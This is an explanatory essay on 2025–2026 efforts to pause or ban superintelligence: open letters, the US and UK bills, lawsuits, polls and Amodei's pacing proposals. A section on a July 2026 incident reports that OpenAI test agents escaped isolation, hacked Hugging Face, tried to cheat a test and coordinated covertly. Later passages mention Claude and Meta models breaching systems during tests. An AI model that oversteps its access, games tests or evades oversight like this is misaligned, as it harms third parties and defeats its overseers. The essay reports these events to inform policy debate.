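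The pause was likely to fail because of its design. A company that stopped alone would have fallen behind its competitors, and the letter's only proposal for making them all stop at once was government action, but no government acted.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for the prohibition that Sanders later quoted in his data center bill, including the two conditions for lifting it. A short introduction lists dangers ranging from people becoming economically useless to human extinction.

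The wording attracted people who agree on little else. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named as signatories the Duke and Duchess of Sussex; Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks; and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted five Nobel laureates and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

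The institute's list of its open letters gives 134,015 signatures for the statement. The statement's site gives 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The lower total is probably an earlier count.

Bloomberg's headline called this a ban and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter called it a moratorium, and both have a point.

### British parliamentarians and ControlAI

More than 100 British politicians have signed the *Campaign Statement* of ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. The signatories include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and members of the UK Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, put the number at more than 125 by the end of July.

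In their statement, these politicians say that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, but they ask only that the government keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. Luciana Berger, the member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that success for her would include serious investment in Britain's own AI, guardrails, and formal recognition that superintelligence is a security threat. A lawmaker who wants Britain to build much more AI could sign the statement, so not all 125 signatures should be counted as votes for a prohibition.

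### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran with reduced safeguards on computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. They got around these controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, and then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release.

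The agents (copies of a model, each working on its own task) were trying to cheat on the test by looking for the answers, though many of the problems may have had none. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and that these made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents had been set to work alone, but they found a way to leave messages and began to divide up the work. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) puts the number of agents at around 1,200, based on a report by independent investigators.

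OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. One OpenAI team had noticed some of the same behavior in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand its significance. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

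OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, felt it was more than halfway to a full AI takeover and was not sure there would be another warning before it was too late. But Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. The facts above fit either view. Poor isolation let the agents out, but they then attacked another company, which nobody had asked them to do.

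The outside evidence is limited. OpenAI invited investigators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and from the safety group Redwood Research. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the company limited them to the week of the Hugging Face attack, out of about two months of activity, and to a few days in its offices. They had too much data to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. METR's chief scientist said the AI analysis often accepted the agents' own reasoning too readily.

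### September in Washington and London

Sanders and Casar announced their legislation on 3 September, eight days after OpenAI published its account. Sanders called for an immediate "PAUSE" on advanced AI development and a permanent "BAN" on superintelligence. Axios described him as the first prominent American politician to want an outright ban.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Bernie Sanders's office, relies heavily on promises AI companies had already made. Meta had said it would "stop development" of systems it could not make safe, and OpenAI had said it would "halt further development" in similar circumstances. Anthropic had made a comparable commitment in 2023. Sanders's office argued that none of them had done anything meaningful to keep these promises, and presented the bill as a way to hold the companies to them.

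Five days later the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence in the United Kingdom. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti, who leads ControlAI, calls it the first such bill in the world. Miotti was also offering his own draft bill to members of Congress from both parties. He saw an opportunity in the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer who said that the people building superintelligence believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

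On the weekend of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down without stopping (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Miotti answered that slowing down would not remove the risk of extinction, because the companies would still reach superintelligence. He would prohibit only systems that no human could control and allow all other AI development, including military work.

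When Sanders and Casar introduced their bill on 23 September, several employees of AI companies endorsed it. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said the most likely outcome on the current path was an "existential catastrophe for humanity". He was speaking for himself, not the company.

World leaders at the United Nations also called for a slower pace that week. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed this but wanted practical measures. By 28 September a group of heads of state had issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Responding for the Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2026) argued in *We must pressure AI companies* that the companies should immediately limit their use of recursive self-improvement, a much narrower demand than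 the prohibition the institute had wanted a year before.

In October, about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). They wanted new models to start out isolated from outside networks, but did not ask anyone to stop building them.

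### Asking a judge

On 12 November four nonprofits, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The order they requested would forbid each company to develop or deploy a system more capable than its own best current model, according to Athrappully (2026) in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*. This is narrower than the halt to developing new AI models described in Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, because a company could still make new models that were cheaper or more specialized.

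The plaintiffs have no federal ban to enforce, so they rely on California's unfair competition law. They argue that the companies are violating the state's policy on the safe development of frontier AI, creating a public nuisance, and endangering other people's computer systems. California law also bars a developer from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. To show that the dispute affects them directly, the nonprofits say they have had to divert money and staff from other work. Much of their evidence comes from the companies, including a securities filing in which Anthropic said the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

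The order would set a different ceiling for each company, so whichever one was ahead on the day of the ruling would stay ahead of the other four. A court would also have to decide whether unreleased models count, which matters because the model behind the Hugging Face break-in was internal. Developers that are not defendants, including those in China, could continue.

Two other cases make milder versions of the same request. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida, which had sued OpenAI over harm to children, asked in September for a court order barring new OpenAI models without outside oversight. In October eight more states asked courts to bar the company from building self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had already paused training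 its most capable models and would not resume until they had more safeguards. This was a real pause of the kind the 2023 letter had called for, but it covered only one company, which alone decided when to start again.

| Call | What its authors want | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joy, 2000 | An end to research that is too dangerous | Ban |
| Pause letter, 2023 | No training above GPT-4's level for at least six months | Pause |
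| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support | Ban that can end |
| ControlAI's parliamentary statement | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | Regulation |
| Sanders and Casar, 2026 | No superintelligence ever; no advanced AI development until rules exist | Ban and pause |
| Sobel, 2026 | No superintelligence | Ban |
| Amodei, 2026 | More time between advances | Slower progress |
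| 400 scientists, 2026 | Containment standards and an incident register | Regulation |
| Public Citizen and others, 2026 | Nothing above each company's current best | Ban above a level |

### What the polls asked

Pollsters mix these categories too. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, just before it published its statement. It reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who want a conditional pause with people who want a permanent ban. The institute was also about to launch a campaign on the question, but its result is roughly in line with later polls by organizations with no such stake.

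In a poll that AP-NORC published on 8 October 2026, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both Republicans and Democrats, said that AI is developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

Neither of the 2026 poll questions was about a law. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want Sanders's bill, Amodei's slowdown or just fewer chatbots at work. The polls are good evidence that the public would not be hostile to a ban, but weak evidence that most people want one.

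### Slowing down instead of stopping

Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind. He wrote that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The Hugging Face break-in also alarmed him. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

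He still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their risks to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He expects researchers could learn far more from today's models with an extra year or two. This is a fair point about safety research, but the 2023 signatories also wanted time to write rules and set up regulators, and governments could have started that work with weaker models.

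The September essay proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development. Amodei says this would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also endorsed the idea but doubted that research would slow. He suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, but this would do little about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the companies.

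Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, was more specific about legislation and blunter about a pause. "Stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable," he wrote. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely, though he added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

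The new element is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After finishing a frontier model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports a proposed wait of 60 to 90 days and says Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, each helping to build the next, while a 14-day wait would allow about 26. The rule would not limit how much better each generation can be, and older models could keep working on research during the wait.

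Anthropic also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. Amodei said no safety incident caused the delay and that the company had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

Many critics doubted that this was enough. Common Dreams (2026) collected several of their replies. Sanders said that a driver heading for a cliff should brake, not just ease off the gas. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, said that nothing in the plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, criticized the plan's reliance on testing. They argued that nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model might do later, so regulators could end up approving dangerous work.

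Others questioned whether Anthropic meant it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that the company was winning the race and preparing to go public, and he objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Amodei now says much the same about self-regulation and wants legislation. But Charlie Bullock, of the legal think tank LawAI, replied that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. If Anthropic backs a strong bill in 2027, that will be much better evidence of its intentions than either essay.

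In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asked whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. China would have to stop too, so Amodei's warning about authoritarian states would not apply. He would then have to rely on the benefits of AI and on his confidence that companies can build it safely, which he asserts in his second essay without much argument.

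### Voluntary commitments and resilience

President Trump rejected even a slowdown, replying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's state-run Global Times also dismissed Amodei's plan, calling it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. According to Miotti, Vice President J.D. Vance told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", but the administration has not proposed a law requiring them to stop.

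In September, at the Trump administration's request, the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments with no formal means of enforcement. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Companies that miss the deadline risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, but they will not be fined. The administration has sometimes intervened more directly. Until October, it blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety testing.

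The most developed argument against organizing policy around superintelligence is *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, three computer scientists outside the AI industry. They agree that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep growing quickly, but they expect its effects to arrive more slowly, at the pace people and organizations change how they work. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence, partly because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

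They therefore want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defense against AI's risks. Resilience means being able to absorb an attack or accident and recover, for example by fixing software flaws quickly or watching for new diseases. A country can do much of this without a treaty or any agreement about what counts as superintelligence. As in Kurzweil's answer to Joy, people would keep the technology and improve the defenses.

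Resilience works only if the first serious failures are small enough to survive and learn from. Kapoor and his co-authors expect change to be slow enough to allow that. Miotti and Sanders do not, because they think society might not recover from even one uncontrollable system.

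## What the 2026 bills would prohibit and how they would punish it

In September 2026, legislators in Washington and London introduced bills to stop anyone from building superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) covers the two bills together, but they prohibit rather different things. The American bill's ban is based on how a machine compares with human ability, and the British bill's on how it compares with the power of the state. Both also restrict many AI systems that fall short of superintelligence, and companies would encounter those restrictions first.

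### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The US bill, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House of Representatives, would make it illegal to build or deploy superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as a system that either exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors say the second criterion includes overthrowing the federal government.

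News reports differ on whether the bill would ban a system that only equals human performance. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* uses the sponsors' early wording, "match or exceed", which they dropped before introducing the bill. The text now before Congress covers only systems that exceed human performance, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The early summary also covered any system that someone could easily modify to reach the threshold, but the later release omits this. Without that provision, a company could keep a model that needed only a little fine-tuning to become illegal.

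A court would still have to interpret "exceeds", because the sponsors do not specify whether a model must outperform an average adult or the best specialist in each field. That choice could change the date of the first violation by years. Someone would also have to list the domains. A model that beats nearly everyone at mathematics and programming but often misreads diagrams might be legal or illegal depending on how many kinds of visual work are on the list.

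The bill's ban on "precursor" traits would probably affect real products much sooner. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the text, which defines these as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence and names six. The first is the ability to automate AI research and development or "greatly accelerate" it, and another is the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three of the others: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

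Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of these traits. The ban on funding covers investors, and the ban on possession seems to cover anyone who has downloaded a model's weights. Deployment includes internal use, so a laboratory would still break the law if it kept such a system to itself, as OpenAI had kept the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

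The pause depends instead on training compute. It covers "advanced" AI, meaning systems that took 10^25 or more operations to train, which is ten times the limit in the MIRI draft. According to Stan, the pause would start at once and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. It has no fixed end date, and a president could prolong it by leaving jobs in the department empty or shorten it by hiring quickly and adopting very thin rules.

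Once the pause ended, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before starting development and get approval before releasing the result. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could also order a dangerous system's owners to disconnect it from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. This would require deleting every copy of its weights, which officials could confirm only if they knew how many copies existed.

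People who break the law recklessly could go to prison for up to 20 years. A prosecutor would not have to prove that an executive wanted to build a superintelligence, only that she consciously ignored a serious risk of breaking the law. Tom's Guide describes those at risk as certain company decision-makers and individuals acting without a company, so a junior engineer who followed instructions would apparently not go to prison. The sponsors' own releases compare the sentence with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, although Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* attributes the comparison to press coverage.

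Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The government could also seize the intellectual property and assets involved in a violation. Investors in an AI laboratory might fear seizure more than any fine, since most of what they own is its models and its ability to make new ones.

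### The British bill

ControlAI wrote the UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with the help of Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes the bill as a first step toward an international agreement. ControlAI published its draft before Alex Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September, so the version in Parliament may differ in places.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A system with these abilities would qualify even if it had never harmed anybody or its owners trusted it completely. The definition makes no comparison with human intelligence, so a fairly unintelligent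 program might also qualify. For example, malware that could adapt to its surroundings well enough to shut down the army's communications would arguably be a superintelligence under the bill.

Because nobody wants to discover such a system by watching it defeat the army, much of the draft is about precursors, which come in three kinds. A precursor resource is a measurable input, and the Home Secretary would have to list compute as one. A precursor skill is an ability that suggests a system is getting close. The draft names four:

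- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into acts that cause serious harm
- obtaining enough money or credit to acquire infrastructure, staff or other resources
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons or armed robots

A system counts as having one of these skills only if it can use the skill without meaningful human direction. A precursor accelerant is a research goal that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. The Home Secretary would have to list automated AI research as one and could add others with Parliament's approval.

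The rules would be strictest for accelerants. Anyone who intentionally pursued one would face the same penalties as someone who built a superintelligence. Developers would have to take precautions against materially improving a model's precursor skills, such as filtering the training data and not rewarding those skills in training. Suppliers could keep selling compute, though the large ones would have to keep records of their customers.

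The definition of automated research in ControlAI's draft has a gap. AI counts as working with "material autonomy" if it shapes the goals, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. A laboratory could therefore let AI do nearly all the work as long as someone signed off on each stage, and even cursory approval might be enough. The clause on precursor skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but the clause on research omits those words. This looks like an oversight, and Parliament could fix it with one line.

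### Recklessness and punishment in the British draft

Developing a superintelligence, or helping to develop one, would be a crime if done intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk. Recklessness requires a substantial risk that the work would lead to a superintelligence or help someone build one. The person must also have failed to consider that risk properly, or gone ahead where a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have.

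ControlAI made both substantial risk and recklessness easier to prove. A court would presume a substantial risk if the work had materially improved a precursor skill. If the developer had also ignored the required precautions, and this was connected with the risk, that would establish recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary.

Suppose a London company trains a model to write better software and finds that it has also become much better at breaking into networks. The court would start by presuming a substantial risk, even though the company did not intend the model to gain that ability. The outcome would then depend on whether the company had taken the risk seriously, for example by testing the model early and acting on the results.

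The court would have to consider any extra precautions a developer took, except those meant to manage a superintelligence after it exists. So a company could not defend itself by citing its research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Someone who deliberately set out to build a superintelligence also could not cite its benefits or compliance with the industry's voluntary codes as a defense. The drafters evidently don't believe anybody knows how to build one safely, and they don't want juries to hear arguments about it.

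The maximum sentence would be life imprisonment. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, so one with a turnover of £20 billion could owe £2 billion. If the company continued the offense, the court could add up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day, or about £2.7 million in the same example. The court would also have to order everything relevant to the crime, including weights, data, code and hardware, to be forfeited and then destroyed, except for items needed as evidence.

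More people could face prison under ControlAI's bill than under the American one. Anyone who takes part in activities that contribute to another person's offense would be treated as having committed it. To avoid liability, a junior engineer would need to show that she did not intend to take part in anything that might be illegal, could not reasonably have known that she was doing so, and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it. ControlAI softened this with two schemes that the Home Secretary would have to set up within six months. One would protect developers who report their own accidents, provided they had taken specified precautions, and the other would give whistleblowers who act in good faith immunity from prosecution.

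The draft would also let the Home Secretary order a developer to stop using a model for up to six months if one of the model's precursor skills was approaching a level that threatened national security, even if the developer had broken no law. The Home Secretary could renew the order after explaining the reasons to Parliament.

The clause that sets fines for ignoring the precautions cites the wrong subsection. It refers to an offense under section 13(7), which only requires the minister to keep reviewing the written assessment that justifies those precautions. The offense is in section 13(9), so on a literal reading the fines would apply to nothing.

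### Three machines under four definitions

*Dune* bans machines that resemble a human mind, while the ban in *The Robots of Gotham* depends on whether a machine is autonomous, meaning that it acts on its own decisions. The table compares how these two fictional rules and the two bills would treat a frontier model of December 2026, a model that only designs proteins, and a thousand cooperating agents.

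| Rule | Frontier model | Protein-design model | A thousand cooperating agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Act | Illegal as a precursor; arguable as a superintelligence | Probably legal, unless it could help design weapons | Illegal if the agents have a listed trait; unclear if only the group does |
| UK draft | Probably legal to keep, but hard to improve | Legal | A superintelligence if together they could overpower the authorities |
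| *Dune* | Illegal | Legal, except to a strict reader | Illegal, because each agent resembles a mind |
| *The Robots of Gotham* | Depends on whether it acts as an agent | Legal | Illegal |

In their September release, Sanders and Casar wrote that AI models can already automate research to build smarter AI. The bill treats this ability as a precursor trait, so by the sponsors' own account it would outlaw some current models, as Reason points out. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. The bill covers systems that "automate" research as well as those that "greatly accelerate" it. A company's lawyer could argue that doubling the pace does not "greatly accelerate" research, but it would be harder to dispute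 that the models automate it.

There is also good evidence that current models have the hacking trait. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI's models got into four other services besides Hugging Face. Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations during tests, and a Meta model hacked another company after a testing mistake gave it internet access.

It is harder to decide whether such a model is also a superintelligence. Greg Brockman thought OpenAI's Astra might qualify as AGI, but AGI means roughly human-level ability, and the US bill requires more than that for superintelligence. Expert witnesses could argue about this for weeks, so a prosecutor would have little reason to raise it when they could use the precursor clause instead.

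In Britain, a company could probably keep selling the same model. The draft bans deploying or operating a superintelligence, but not a model that only has precursor skills. The next version would get the company into trouble, because better coding ability tends to come with better hacking ability. The British approach disrupts existing customers less, but it has the odd result that a company that already has a dangerous model could keep it, while a competitor that tried to catch up might be committing a crime.

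Herbert's commandment is the easiest of the four to apply here, because a machine that converses and reasons like a person clearly resembles a human mind. Under the autonomy rule in *The Robots of Gotham*, legality depends on how a model is used. A model that only answers questions does little on its own, but the same model may be illegal once someone gives it a computer and a long task.

Scientists use protein-design models to propose new molecules, mainly for medicines. Such a model may be far better than any human at this job, but it can't do most others, so it isn't a superintelligence under the US bill. It probably took far fewer than 10^25 operations to train, so the pause wouldn't apply either. But it might have the trait of helping to design biological weapons, since a model that can design a protein to block a virus might also help design a toxin. The bill would leave a judge or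 the new department to decide how much help is too much. Casar is keen on the medical breakthroughs that AI might bring, and an explicit exemption for supervised medical research would serve that goal better than a judge's discretion.

Under the British draft, the model would be legal because it can't act independently. A chemist chooses the target, reads the output and runs the laboratory. This is a good feature of the draft, but it would not stop a chemist who wanted to make a weapon, so other laws would have to. *Dune*'s rule would also allow the model, since folding proteins is not much like thinking, unless the rule is read as strictly as it is by believers who would give up even simple computers.

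Much of the alarm over the Hugging Face incident was about what the agents did together. About 1,200 agents took part, and according to Bernie Sanders's office they sent one another tens of thousands of messages. One read, "We should obey collective".

If each agent can hack, the US bill bans the underlying model, however many copies are running. A thousand copies of a weaker model with no listed trait are a harder case. The definition refers to "an AI", so a court would have to decide whether the group is one system or a thousand. The 10^25 limit wouldn't help, because it counts the operations used to train a model, which don't increase when more copies run.

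The British definition suits this case better. A group of agents that could together disable the police would have the same power over the authorities whether a court counted one machine or a thousand, though prosecutors would still have to persuade the court that the group was a single "system". The draft addresses a similar risk by requiring the Home Secretary to report every year on the "aggregation or coalescence" of capabilities that could bring precursor skills close to a dangerous level. An explicit statement that cooperating agents count as one system would be more useful than this reporting duty.

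Of the four rules, the autonomy rule fits the agents best, because nobody had asked the ones at OpenAI to work together. But it would also forbid many harmless agents that book travel or sort email, and it would not cover a very capable model whose owner directed each step.

### Objections and replies

The objection that the US bill would ban existing products is correct, at least for the most capable ones. Tom's Guide says the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, and Casar has said it would not pause all AI. Neither statement contradicts Reason, because many chatbots are too small for the pause and have none of the listed traits. Casar has not denied that the bill would affect frontier models, and in the September release he promised it would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including AI that develops new AI in place of humans. The sponsors are open about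 this in their releases, but someone who knew only the bill's title might well think it concerned only machines that don't exist yet.

Reason's complaint about vagueness is stronger. The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it, though Casar presents stopping it as a central purpose. Almost any improvement in AI might be one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The list of six traits narrows that phrase, but some of the traits are also broad. Plenty of harmless software can deceive humans, including a poker program that bluffs. People who could go to prison for 20 years should be able to tell in advance what is illegal, and that would be hard from this list alone.

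The sponsors' answer is to have the department write detailed rules with advice from scientists. This is a normal way to make law about a complicated subject, since a test for hacking ability written into a statute would probably go out of date. But the ban on precursors would already be law while the department was still hiring. Delaying criminal penalties until the department had published its tests would solve much of the problem and leave the pause in place.

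The British draft deals with vagueness more thoroughly. Before making rules on precautions, the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament an assessment of the threats, how each precaution reduces them, and why the precautions are no more restrictive than necessary. She would have to review it at least every six months. A developer would still not know exactly when an improvement in a skill is "material", because the draft leaves that to the judgment of a person with relevant expertise. Experts may disagree, and whether a developer receives a life sentence could depend on which expert the court believes.

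Free speech comes up in two ways, one of which concerns models that persuade. A rule against manipulation could easily become a rule against AI that changes people's political views, so ControlAI excluded any expression, opinion or other conduct protected by Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Talking voters into supporting a different party would not count as evidence that a model has the manipulation skill, but talking someone into poisoning a neighbor would.

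The other concerns research. In 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, a US federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, so a company could argue that a ban on "developing" a system punishes people for writing. The government would probably answer that it is regulating the training and running of models, much as it regulates building reactors without banning physics books. That answer works well for a training run on thousands of chips but less well for a researcher who publishes a better algorithm. The British draft might apply to her if she meant to help build a superintelligence.

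ControlAI's own draft is considerably stricter than Miotti's assurance that he would allow all AI development short of uncontrollable systems, including military work. The draft binds the Crown, so it applies to the government and the armed forces. If the Ministry of Defence trained a model to attack enemy networks on its own, it would be improving a precursor skill, though it might avoid prosecution by keeping a human officer in meaningful control.

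Some critics accept much of the bill's purpose but object to its permanence. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, could accept a temporary pause, perhaps for years, and has wanted a federal AI agency since he testified to the Senate in 2023. He opposes a permanent ban that the United States adopts alone. He was responding to the announcement of 3 September, and the sponsors have since narrowed the definition, but the ban is still permanent and binds only one country. Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry had made the same complaint about a domestic pause. The bill would require the government to seek international agreements, but the ban would take effect without waiting for them.

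The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". Seven weeks later, it joined the California lawsuit that would cap what five companies may build. That request is hardly measured, though a court order binding five companies would be much easier to undo than a federal statute.

### Licensing, and what governments can do already

Three other proposals in Congress would regulate frontier AI without banning superintelligence, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for testing, and let the government block dangerous models, but none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company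 released an advanced model, so it is the closest to a licensing law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintentional harm their models do to others. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. All three would let a company that satisfied the regulator keep building more capable systems indefinitely, whereas the Sanders and Casar bill would ban superintelligence regardless of test results.

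The US government has already forced a company to withdraw frontier models without any of these laws. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 setting up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. The order said that it did not require licensing. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls, which govern what may be sold or sent abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

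This episode weakens the argument that governments could never stop a frontier company, since the Commerce Department did so in a day, though it only briefly interrupted the availability of two models. Export controls are a poor tool for stopping a laboratory from developing a model and using it internally, which is where recursive self-improvement would happen. They also give officials wide discretion. The administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework in early November, according to The Information. A statute with published definitions, even vague ones, would at least let a company know what it had to do and give it something to argue about in court.

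### Chances of passage

Neither American bill has left committee. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027, so Sanders and Casar would have to introduce theirs again. The next Congress may be more favorable to such a ban. Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona responded by calling for a pause, regulation and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Casar said in September that the bill should be a top priority if his party won.

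The other votes that month are weak evidence of support for the bill. By Landes's account, voters approved about 33 of some 45 local ballot measures on data centers, but they were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. People who opposed a data center for those reasons may have had no opinion on superintelligence.

The president is the larger obstacle. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He seemed to be using the word in his own sense, but he said explicitly that he would not rein in the technology. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers and would require many Republican votes. A full ban is therefore very unlikely to become law before his term ends in January 2029.

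A smaller bill has better prospects. In a podcast interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement and thought that some Republicans might support it. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which leaves the term undefined. A bill on self-improvement alone would need to define it, and the British draft's list of research tasks would be a reasonable starting point.

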